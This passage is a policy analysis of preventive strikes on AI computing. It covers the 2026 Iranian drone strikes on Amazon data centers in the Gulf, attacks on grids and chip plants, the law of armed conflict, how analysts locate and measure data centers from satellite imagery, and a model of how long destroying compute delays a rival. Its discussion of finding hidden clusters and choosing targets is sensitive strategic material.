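That belief in irreversible dominance could be wrong, as Kennedy's fears about China mostly were. Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who expected a nuclear China to be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy, and that an attack would have done much more harm than good. But Robert Johnson, one of those officials, could study how China had used its army and how other states had behaved with nuclear weapons. An official arguing against alarm about AI would have less evidence, because nobody can yet study how a state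 behaves with superintelligence. Preventing an attack would then depend more on fear of retaliation.

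## Damage to data centers, power grids and chip plants in recent wars

Several states have recently attacked data centers, power grids and chip plants, though only in wars they were already fighting. The best-documented attack on data centers is Iran's strike on Amazon's sites in the Persian Gulf in March 2026.

### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries. On March 1, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Shahed 136 drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In Bahrain, a drone that came down near a third AWS site damaged it. Some accounts, including *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), date the strikes to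 March 2. They are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026).

AWS's statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), listed structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* gives more detail from an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks of servers were out of service and five more were affected, water had entered the building, and the cooling had failed. That is a small number of racks for a large data center, which can hold thousands. If the document is complete, most of the servers survived the explosion but could not run in a wet, uncooled building.

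By most estimates, a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a large data center costs hundreds of millions or more. The UAE has modern air defenses, but at least two drones got through them, and the data centers had been built to keep out intruders rather than to withstand an air attack.

AWS divides its UAE region into three "availability zones", each with one or more data centers and its own power, cooling and network connections, so that the region can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes took two of the three offline, more than the design could handle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Bahrain region lost one zone. The outages disrupted several large UAE banks, two payment companies, and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem.

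Customers recovered at different speeds. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its service was fully restored. Customers whose data existed only in the damaged buildings had to wait, and some never got it back.

### Nine months without a full repair

AWS warned in its first statements that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 24. On April 1, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported a fire at a site in Bahrain linked to AWS, based on a Financial Times source. Another Bahrain zone failed that month, taking the whole region offline. At the end of April, AWS expected repairs to take several more months, according to Centrum.cz.

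In July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which had claimed the March attacks, said it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The claim, reported in TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), remains unconfirmed. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since April, so observers could not check the claim by looking for a new outage.

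On September 15 AWS said it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work continued on the other two UAE zones. AWS promised updates on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. The September statement was still the most recent information on repairs when TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) appeared on December 3. The outage has lasted nine months so far, with no date for full repair.

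Nine months is a poor estimate of how long one raid would close a data center, because Bahrain came under attack more than once and AWS had little reason to hurry expensive equipment into a country where drones might destroy it again. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in. But an attack on AI data centers might come during a longer war, with the same delays.

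How much a strike holds back a rival's AI depends more on how soon the computing work can resume than on how long the building takes to repair. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in AWS's Bahrain region had moved elsewhere before it went down in April. They could move because AWS had spare capacity in other countries. An AI company with enough spare accelerators could recover in much the same way, while one already using every chip it had would lose computing power until it could buy or rent more. The data permanently lost had no copy elsewhere, and a company is unlikely to keep its best model in only one place.

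### Cloud sites and training clusters

The Amazon sites ran ordinary software for many customers, and AWS could move that work one customer at a time. AI strategists worry about large training runs, in which thousands of accelerators work on the same task, so damage to part of a site might stop the whole run. Developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, though, and could resume from the last copy if they had another suitable cluster. The events in the Gulf don't show how long that would take.

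The political circumstances were also different. The buildings belonged to an American company but stood in two small countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States was already at war with Iran. A strike on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's homeland.

Ukraine's October 2026 strikes on Yandex's supercomputers come closer in both respects, since they hit AI hardware inside a nuclear-armed country. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Russia had been fighting a full-scale war against Ukraine for more than four years and was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so it had far fewer unused conventional responses than a country at peace would have.

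### What Iran said it wanted

Iran's semi-official Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was attacked deliberately, "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Just Security notes that it is unclear how a drone strike could identify anything. Tom's Hardware reports a simpler explanation from the IRGC, that AWS hosts American military work there. Bahrain is an odd target to name, since it was the only one of the three sites that no drone hit directly. Iran may have aimed at it and missed, or aimed at something else and claimed the damage afterwards.

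The Intercept (2026) notes that nobody outside the governments and companies involved knows whether the attacks hindered any army. The US military uses AWS. Several news organizations reported that during the attacks on Iran it used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to help assess intelligence and identify targets. But American rules generally keep government data in the United States or on military premises. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that the more sensitive workloads stay in US-only facilities, though the strikes may have affected contractors' data and other material not used in operations.

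*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that Iran's wider purpose was to restore deterrence by hurting the Gulf countries that support the United States, using up their air defense missiles and imposing economic costs. On this view, it hardly mattered what the servers were doing, as long as the damage was visible and expensive.

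Iran's later threats fit that explanation well. In March the IRGC published a list of possible targets that included Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud sites in Israel and several Gulf states, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. The same month it named 17 American companies, including Meta and Apple, and the Emirati AI company G42. It has also threatened Stargate, a $30 billion AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and Nvidia, which would be much closer to the kind of target AI strategists discuss.

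In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. On November 30, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had threatened that if the United States attacked again, Iran could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by striking data centers in the region. TechSpot says such strikes would not bring down the American economy, though a sustained campaign would probably hurt the region's.

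Rezaei is threatening data centers to make the United States stop bombing Iran. He chose them because Americans value them and Iranian weapons can reach them. The deterrence theory MAIM also relies on threats to data centers, but their purpose is to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance, and Rezaei is not objecting to what the computers might invent. It is too early to tell whether Iran's threat will work. The March strikes did not end the war, and heavy fighting continued until April.

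Iran's strikes have not driven AI companies out of the Gulf, so if Iran hoped to make the region too dangerous for American computing, it has not yet succeeded. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in October that construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects, despite much higher insurance costs and some delays. The UAE is considering spreading its largest planned AI campus over several sites.

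### Ukraine's power grid and Russia's chip plants

A data center cannot run for long without electricity, so a state could try to stop a rival's AI by attacking its power supply. Russia's large-scale attacks on Ukraine's grid, which began in October 2022, show how hard it is to keep a large country's electricity off. On November 23, 2022, missiles blacked out most of the country and cut its nuclear plants off from the grid. Engineers reconnected the plants within two days, although many homes went without reliable power for much longer. By April 2023, Ukraine had enough electricity to resume the exports it had stopped six months earlier.

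The damage was more lasting in 2024, when Russia destroyed a large share of Ukraine's generating capacity. In June, President Volodymyr Zelensky put the loss at 9 gigawatts, half of what the country had used at its peak the previous winter. Engineers can often route power around a damaged part of the network or replace equipment if they have spares, but rebuilding a large power station can take years. Ukraine's allies sent many spares, and the grid kept working, but with long scheduled blackouts.

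Ukraine's experience suggests that an attacker would have to strike a power grid repeatedly, and that much of the harm would fall on homes and hospitals. A government that considered AI vital could keep its data centers running during a shortage while ordinary customers went without electricity. Data centers with their own power plants would depend less on the grid. China and the United States also have much larger power systems than Ukraine, though neither has Ukraine's experience of repairing one during attacks.

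Attacks on chip plants take longer to have an effect, because they reduce only the supply of new chips. Ukrainian drones struck Kremniy El, a maker of electronics for Russian weapons in Bryansk, in October 2024 and January 2025. After the second attack, the company said six drones had damaged production buildings and a store of finished goods, and it had suspended work. In June 2025, drones hit VNIIR-Progress, a plant in Cheboksary that makes electronics to protect weapons from jamming. The regional governor announced a temporary halt to production, and Ukraine attacked the plant again in July.

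Drones can evidently stop an electronics plant for a while. Ukraine attacked repeatedly, which suggests it did not think one raid had been enough. Outsiders can hardly measure how much output a secretive military supplier has lost, even when it announces that work has stopped. Russia can also buy many simpler chips abroad, so any loss is harder to see in the weapons it produces.

These plants are a weak guide to how strikes would affect the factories that make AI accelerators. Those factories, mostly in Taiwan, use far more precise equipment from very few suppliers, and few other factories could take over their work. They would probably take longer to recover than a Russian plant making older types of chip.

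### Whether a data center is a lawful target

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force, and the law of armed conflict governs how it fights. The Security Council applied the Charter when it condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The law of armed conflict binds the attacker and the victim equally. It would apply from the first bomb of a preventive strike, because hostilities between two states are enough to create an armed conflict.

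Under this law, every object is either a military objective or a protected civilian object. A 1977 treaty defines a data center as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but Just Security explains that customary law imposes the same test on them.

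A data center qualifies as a target only if that particular center serves military action, for example by processing intelligence or running software that helps choose targets. Its owner's contract with an army is not enough. A center that stored only the personnel records of park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would not qualify. If an army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one copy can still offer an advantage, but a smaller one.

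An attacker must establish what a building is before attacking it, and must treat it as civilian if in doubt. If Iran really bombed the Amazon sites to find out what they were for, it broke this rule.

Commercial data centers are difficult cases because the same building may serve an army, a bank and a hospital. The prevailing view is that military use makes the whole building a military objective. The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

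Governments and lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to civilian servers in a data center that also holds military ones. The United States and Israel say the attacker need not count it once an indivisible building is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must count it, and must consider a more limited method, such as a cyber operation against the military's servers alone. The ICRC's view would restrict attacks on large cloud sites much more, since most of what they hold is civilian.

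Both sides of that argument agree that an attacker has to count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those caused by a hospital losing a critical service. Inconvenience does not count, so a few days without online banking would not make an attack disproportionate. It remains unsettled whether a computer system's loss of function counts as damage if nothing physical breaks. An attacker may have trouble foreseeing the harm, because cloud companies seldom disclose which services run in which building.

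Lawyers have reached different conclusions about whether the Amazon strikes were lawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) says they were likely war crimes, as attacks on a civilian population. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says a data center that sustains military targeting could well qualify as a military target, but finds no public evidence that these did. Just Security gives no final verdict, but says the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not about to get one. That seems the soundest position, since the deciding facts are still secret. SMEX, a digital rights group, holds that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, and wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming targets.

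Armies can reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military work out of buildings that civilians also use, and the law requires this where feasible. Separation is becoming harder as armies rely more on commercial AI. If a company's data center runs a model that helps an army pick targets during a war, the enemy has a serious legal argument for attacking it. In a war between the United States and China, that argument could apply to some of the sites that run frontier models.

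A preventive strike on a training cluster would be much harder to justify. Just Security notes that training a model that an army later uses does not make a data center a lawful target, because the site itself must be in military use or intended for it. A state attacking to prevent a rival's superintelligence would have to argue that the rival's army intended to run the finished system there, and the law requires far more than speculation about future use. A government that bombed a half-trained model would have to show what the model would be able to do, who would use it and where, and it probably wouldn't know any of this for certain.

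## What outsiders can learn about a rival's AI sites and training runs

Before a government could decide to strike a rival's AI, it would have to find the rival's large data centers, judge how much computing power they hold, and learn what is being trained there and how close the rival is to a dangerous capability. Researchers using only public sources can find many of the sites and estimate their size fairly well, but they learn far less about the work inside.

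### Finding and measuring large sites

Epoch AI keeps a public inventory of 96 AI data centers, which together have 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and permits, then look for the buildings in satellite images. They tell a data center from a warehouse or a factory by its outdoor cooling units, row of backup generators and substation. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

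Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers estimate the number of chips at a site from a photograph. Because the chips' power ends up as heat, the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They allow for heat from other equipment to get the power available for computing, then divide that by the power each chip and its supporting hardware need. If they don't know which chips the owner installed, they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Epoch expresses the result in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would match the site's peak performance.

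The method works well where Epoch can check it. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch calculates that 80 percent of its estimates of the electrical power available for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Its estimates of chip numbers are less certain because they also depend on guessing the chip type. Some mistakes are much larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

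Large sites also take time to build. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and free satellite images are good enough to show the land being cleared. But the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, so an inventory of sites soon goes out of date. Governments have better satellites than Epoch does, and companies can buy analysis similar to Epoch's from the firm SemiAnalysis, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

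### How concentrated the computing is

Epoch estimates that its inventory covers about 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites are American. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in an earlier edition, and attributes the low number to what open sources can verify rather than to where China is building. Many American local governments put permits online, which gives Epoch a second source that it often lacks elsewhere.

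The five largest sites have about 26 percent of the power in the inventory. If the inventory covers 45 percent of world compute, and compute is roughly proportional to power, those five hold about 12 percent of the world total. Because the coverage figure is uncertain, their share could be between 8 and 20 percent. Four of the five are in the United States and the other is in Malaysia. The four American sites hold about 10 percent of world compute and a larger share of American compute.

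Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Concentrated ownership makes the industry easier to regulate, but it doesn't make the compute easier to bomb, because each company spreads its chips over many places.

China's best-documented site is a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch checked the result. The cooling equipment on four buildings, one not yet operating, implied a capacity of 286 megawatts, reasonably close to the 304 megawatts the substation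 could supply and the 230 megawatts the backup generators could supply.

Working out what share of Chinese compute that is requires a national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives separate estimates by two writers. The first, about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, adds up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing rented from Western companies. The second, 2.8 million, is based on how much computing Chinese users need. The close match provides less support than it seems to, because the second estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. The plausible range is 10 to 30 percent, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

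On these figures, Horinger has about 3 percent of China's compute, although Xataka says it may be Huawei's largest site in the country. China has either spread its chips over many places or built larger sites that outsiders have not catalogued. Outsiders have many buildings to check. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, though most of them probably do ordinary computing.

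### Hidden sites and missing chips

A government that feared an attack might try to conceal a cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how large a hidden cluster could be by working out how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Of the 20.2 million ever made, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them and could probably trace much of the rest, which leaves about a million. That is a rough upper limit, and a hidden cluster would reach it only if one government had gathered all the missing chips in one place. The limit also assumes that chips with known owners aren't hidden, but a company can own a chip without revealing where it is.

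According to the paper, hiding a site of 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult but not impossible. Such a site would be larger than Horinger. If its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, it could in about ten weeks match the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch lists in a summary of its findings. Newer models may have used more, but developers often don't disclose the figure. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so a hidden site that stopped growing would soon be too small for the largest runs.

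Estimates of smuggling give some idea of how many chips are already outside official view. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to keep the chips' locations secret, even without military orders to do so.

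Power and heat are the main obstacles to hiding a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Analysts could look for that demand on the public grid, but reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much or more, so a state might generate the power secretly. Burying the site would hide the building but not the digging, though a tunnel for a data center may look the same as any other tunnel. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build a seabed cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

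Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think a determined enough military project might manage it. Both can be right because they are discussing data centers of different sizes. Hiding a million chips looks very hard, but hiding tens of thousands looks feasible for a government that accepts higher costs and slower construction.

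Other sources can help find such places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts, and suggests using them with inspections of suspect buildings. Without an agreement to allow inspections, a spy agency would have to rely on the other sources alone.

### From computing power to capability

Outsiders cannot tell what a cluster is for from its size alone. A data center that runs chatbots can use as much power as one that trains a new model. Epoch says that average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which shows only that the chips are fairly busy. Outsiders may not even know who is using a site, since AI companies rent much of their computing and often keep the arrangements for particular sites secret.

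A foreign government that learned a company had begun an enormous training run would still not know exactly how capable the resulting model would be. The company itself would not know, and the government would have much less information. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that developers have not been able to predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. Developers can also improve a model a great deal after the main training run, by training it further or giving it better tools.

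The idea of one decisive training run made more sense when most training meant feeding a model text for a few months. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of running the model on problems. A company can continue this training for as long as it is useful, so there may be no particular week in which the model becomes dangerous.

AI systems that do AI research make the line even harder to draw. Suppose a company has thousands of copies of a model writing code and running experiments. Most strategists would call this ordinary software development if people choose the experiments, but if the models choose them, it may be what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI develops better AI without human help. The same chips would do much the same work in both cases, and satellite images can't show who makes the decisions. Abecassis expects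 companies to move from one to the other gradually, so no single step would look large enough to justify an attack.

People and computer networks are therefore better sources than power lines. An employee might know what a model did in internal tests, and a hacker might copy the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and intercepted communications as methods. None of these is sure to work. An employee may see only part of a project or exaggerate its success, and the target may plant false documents.

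Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks China can observe American AI work more easily than the United States can observe China's, because security at Western labs is lax and Chinese companies work closely with a government that watches its own people. Leading Chinese companies do publish many of their models, so American researchers can test them directly, though only after release. If Arnold is right, China, which has more reason to fear a breakthrough abroad, is also better informed, and that might spare it some false alarms.

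CNAS recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. Analysts can estimate inputs such as chips and power from outside, but they need an unreleased model's test results, or the model itself, to know whether it has passed a threshold. Inputs are also weak evidence of intentions. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for China's AI community, as it is for Silicon Valley's, so a growing stock of Chinese chips would not prove that China was trying to build AGI.

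### Whether rivals can see enough to deter each other

MAIM, the theory of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, requires each state to notice when the other bids for dominance. Arnold argues that states often won't notice, because chips and data centers are easy to count but a new algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data may matter more. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

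He also worries that agencies would have to watch a dozen or more American developers, or their Chinese counterparts, many with several sites, and that rapid progress at any one of them might be over before analysts understood it. Spying is also dangerous because a spy who can read a lab's test results may be able to steal its methods too, and a government that catches the spy cannot easily tell which he came for.

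Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state could threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections. Abecassis objects that this reasoning is circular. A threat to sabotage dangerous projects is only believable if the state can already recognize one, and it wants the inspections because it can't. It would have to threaten something it can see instead, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, which would be closer to blackmail and more likely to lead to war.

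Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 to Arnold's critique, which had appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think there would be time to react, since most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

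The first reply is correct that Hendrycks and colleagues did not create the uncertainty, and that two rivals without any theory of deterrence would still have to guess. But that does not help an analyst tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and governments following MAIM would have to act on that judgment. The argument about time depends on forecasts of something that has never happened. An agency would also need to notice the recursion, convince a skeptical leader and try milder measures within those months, before anyone considered bombing.

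Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a rival that strengthens its defenses and refuses inspections despite repeated warnings confirms its hostile intentions. This is the weakest part of their reply, because a rival may have other reasons to refuse. A company may want to protect trade secrets, and a government may fear that the inspectors' findings would help an attacker choose targets. Iran refuses to allow normal inspections while it is threatened with more bombing, so its refusal does not show whether it is building a weapon.

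Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Outsiders can observe both far better than they can observe a model's abilities. But the rule would also stop a lot of harmless work, and Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits.

### Striking the wrong program or missing the right one

An attacker could bomb a program that was never dangerous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is close to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. An attacker could also miss a dangerous program, for instance because its spies fail to learn about a new model design. Better intelligence would reduce both errors, but without it a government can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

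A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose an agency watches 1,000 projects, of which 50 are dangerous, and its warning signs appear in 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about 70 percent of its alarms would be false. With a stricter standard that flags half of the dangerous projects and 2 percent of the harmless ones, it would flag 25 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones. About 43 percent of the alarms would still be false, and the agency would miss 25 dangerous projects.

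Which standard a leader prefers depends on what the leader fears. A leader who thinks one missed project could mean permanent subjection to a rival will accept many false alarms, while one who is thinking mainly about nuclear war will accept few. In Arnold's account, tolerance for false alarms could spread because each side suspects the other would attack if it thought a breakthrough was near. Each therefore has a reason to attack first and knows that its rival does too. Leaders can usually avoid a mistake by waiting for better evidence, but that is hard to recommend to one who believes the breakthrough could come within days.

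### Knowing whether a strike worked

After a strike, satellite images could show burned buildings and wrecked cooling units, and infrared images could show that a site had gone cold. The attacker would then know that the building was out of use, but not whether the project had stopped. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner could move a training run to another facility.

To find out, the attacker would have to notice the same work starting up elsewhere. Epoch's inventory probably misses more than half of the world's AI compute, although an intelligence agency should know of more sites. Even at a known site, the attacker might not see the change. If the chips there were already busy with customers' requests, the owner could switch them to the interrupted run with little effect on the site's power use. China may also have many idle chips. ChinaTalk guesses that 20 percent of the country's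 chips are working at any given moment, though some of the rest are in transit or not yet installed.

The owner would have reasons to misrepresent the damage. It could exaggerate the loss so that the attacker thought the strike had succeeded, then continue its work in secret, much as Iraq did after it lost the Osirak reactor in 1981. Or it could claim that nothing important had been hit, to reassure investors and its own public, and so invite a second strike. The attacker would find it hard to tell an honest statement from either of these. To learn the truth, it would need the same human sources and network access as before the strike, at a time when the owner was questioning its staff and changing its passwords.

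## Models of how long destroying computing would delay a rival

Even if an attacker found and destroyed the right data centers, the rival would still have engineers, money and orders for more chips. The attack would delay the rival only until it replaced the lost computing. In 2026 a researcher published a compute-denial model that simulates attacks on American and Chinese AI computing. It gives a very rough estimate of one to five years to recover from extensive attacks.

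### How the compute-denial model works

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the power of the chips with the quality of the methods developers run on them. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes a gain in effective compute as the increase in scale that would give the same improvement without any new methods. If a better method halves the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

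The researcher first sets a target for the effective compute needed for a certain kind of AI, such as one that does AI research better than people or a superintelligence. The targets come from the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*. The researcher then forecasts how much compute each country will have, using Romeo Dean's projection of global compute growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute. The researcher lowers this to 9 percent by the time of an attack, assuming that China will find it harder to import, smuggle or rent foreign chips.

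Another part of the model, also based on the AI Futures Project's work, estimates how quickly developers find better methods with the compute they have. To simulate an attack, the researcher removes chips from the forecast and calculates how much later the country reaches the target. The attacks vary in how much compute they destroy, whether they also hit the factories that supply new chips, and whether they happen once or continue indefinitely.

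### What the simulated attacks achieve

Destroying the largest data centers alone delays a rival very little, even if it eliminates 50 to 90 percent of the rival's existing compute. Compute is growing so fast that most of the chips the rival will eventually use do not exist yet.

Attacks on the plants that make and package chips work much better, with a longest delay nearly ten times that from hitting data centers. Only a handful of plants produce the most advanced AI chips, and the researcher estimates that losing them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new supply for years. But the attack has to come early, because losing suppliers hardly delays a country that has already installed most of the chips it needs to reach the target.

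Attacking both data centers and chip plants does not greatly increase the maximum delay, but the attack stays effective for longer because a country that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones again. In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90 percent of a country's compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month. This delays the rival far more, but it would amount to a continuous air war against another nuclear power.

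In every scenario, an attack during the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. Longer delays require an earlier attack. The researcher therefore concludes that attacks on compute can postpone superintelligence but cannot permanently deny it to a country determined to build it. In 2025, MIRI had questioned whether sabotage could deny progress, one of its several objections to MAIM.

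The researcher conservatively estimates that a serious attack would involve several dozen targets, assuming that companies keep putting most of their chips in very large sites. Epoch's public inventory covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so an attacker who wanted to destroy 90 percent of American compute today would probably have to hit many sites that public researchers have not identified.

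Timing is an even harder problem for the attacker. As with nuclear programs, an early strike achieves more, but it comes when leaders have the least evidence of danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to limit AI, suggests that waiting also becomes riskier as compute grows, because a country that is behind has less time to respond effectively. In the model, that time is the catch-up time minus the delay in putting a response into effect.

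### Why losing 90 percent of the chips may cost only weeks

A simple calculation reproduces the main result. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute, and that amount grows 2.5-fold a year. An attack destroys 90 units, but new chips keep arriving as planned. Over the next year 150 units arrive, so the country ends the year with 160 units instead of the 250 it would have had without the attack. It gets back to 100 after about eight months.

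After *t* years, the country has 90 fewer units than the 100 × 2.5^*t* it would have had without the attack. It would have reached 1,000 units, ten times its original level, after 2.51 years. It now reaches that level when it would otherwise have had 1,090 units, after 2.61 years, a delay of about five weeks.

A halt in chip supply is much more serious. If no new chips arrive for two years and growth then resumes from where it stopped, the country reaches every later level of computing capacity two years late, even though it loses none of its existing chips. The table adds three variations.

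| What happens | Back to the old level | Delay in reaching ten times the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 90% destroyed, all new chips arrive | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 90% destroyed, half the new chips arrive | 13 months | 10 months |
| No chips destroyed, two-year halt, growth resumes from where it stopped | No loss | 2 years |
| No chips destroyed, two-year halt, deliveries then return to the planned rate | No loss | 5 to 6 months |
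| 90% destroyed and a two-year halt, growth resumes from where it stopped | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 1 month |

The two cases of a halt with no chips destroyed differ only in how the suppliers recover. The country loses the full two years if the chip industry has to expand again from its old size, but less than six months if other factories have grown in the meantime and can deliver at the originally planned rate. An attacker would therefore need to know a lot about the rest of the chip industry to predict the delay.

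All of these figures assume that a usable building and enough power are ready for each new chip. They also measure only how much compute the country has at a given moment, not the work it could have done in the meantime. Measured by total computation since the attack, the five-week delay becomes nearly three months. That is still short for an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of a country's AI chips, but it would not be trivial against a rival only six to nine months ahead.

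### Pooling the surviving chips

After an attack, a government could take chips from many companies and give them to its best AI project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It put China's share at 15 percent and America's at about five times that, so even Google had only about a fifth of American compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the frontier labs still did not use most of the world's AI compute in May 2026.

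The compute-denial model includes a drastic version of pooling, in which the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's surviving chips and 90 percent of all new ones. The company uses them only for AI research and stops serving customers, who in the model would otherwise initially use 37 percent of its best compute.

Suppose the leading company has 20 of its country's 100 units of compute. An attack that destroys 90 percent of every company's chips would leave it with 2, but pooling would give it 9. If the attack destroys only half of the country's chips, pooling would give it 45, more than twice what it had before. With these figures, the attacker has to destroy about 78 percent of the country's compute before the leading project has less than it started with.

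In the simulations, pooling the victim's remaining compute in its leading project nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip plants. If the attacker hits only the supply of new chips, pooling can leave that project with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The researcher gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that alarms the US government into nationalizing American compute.

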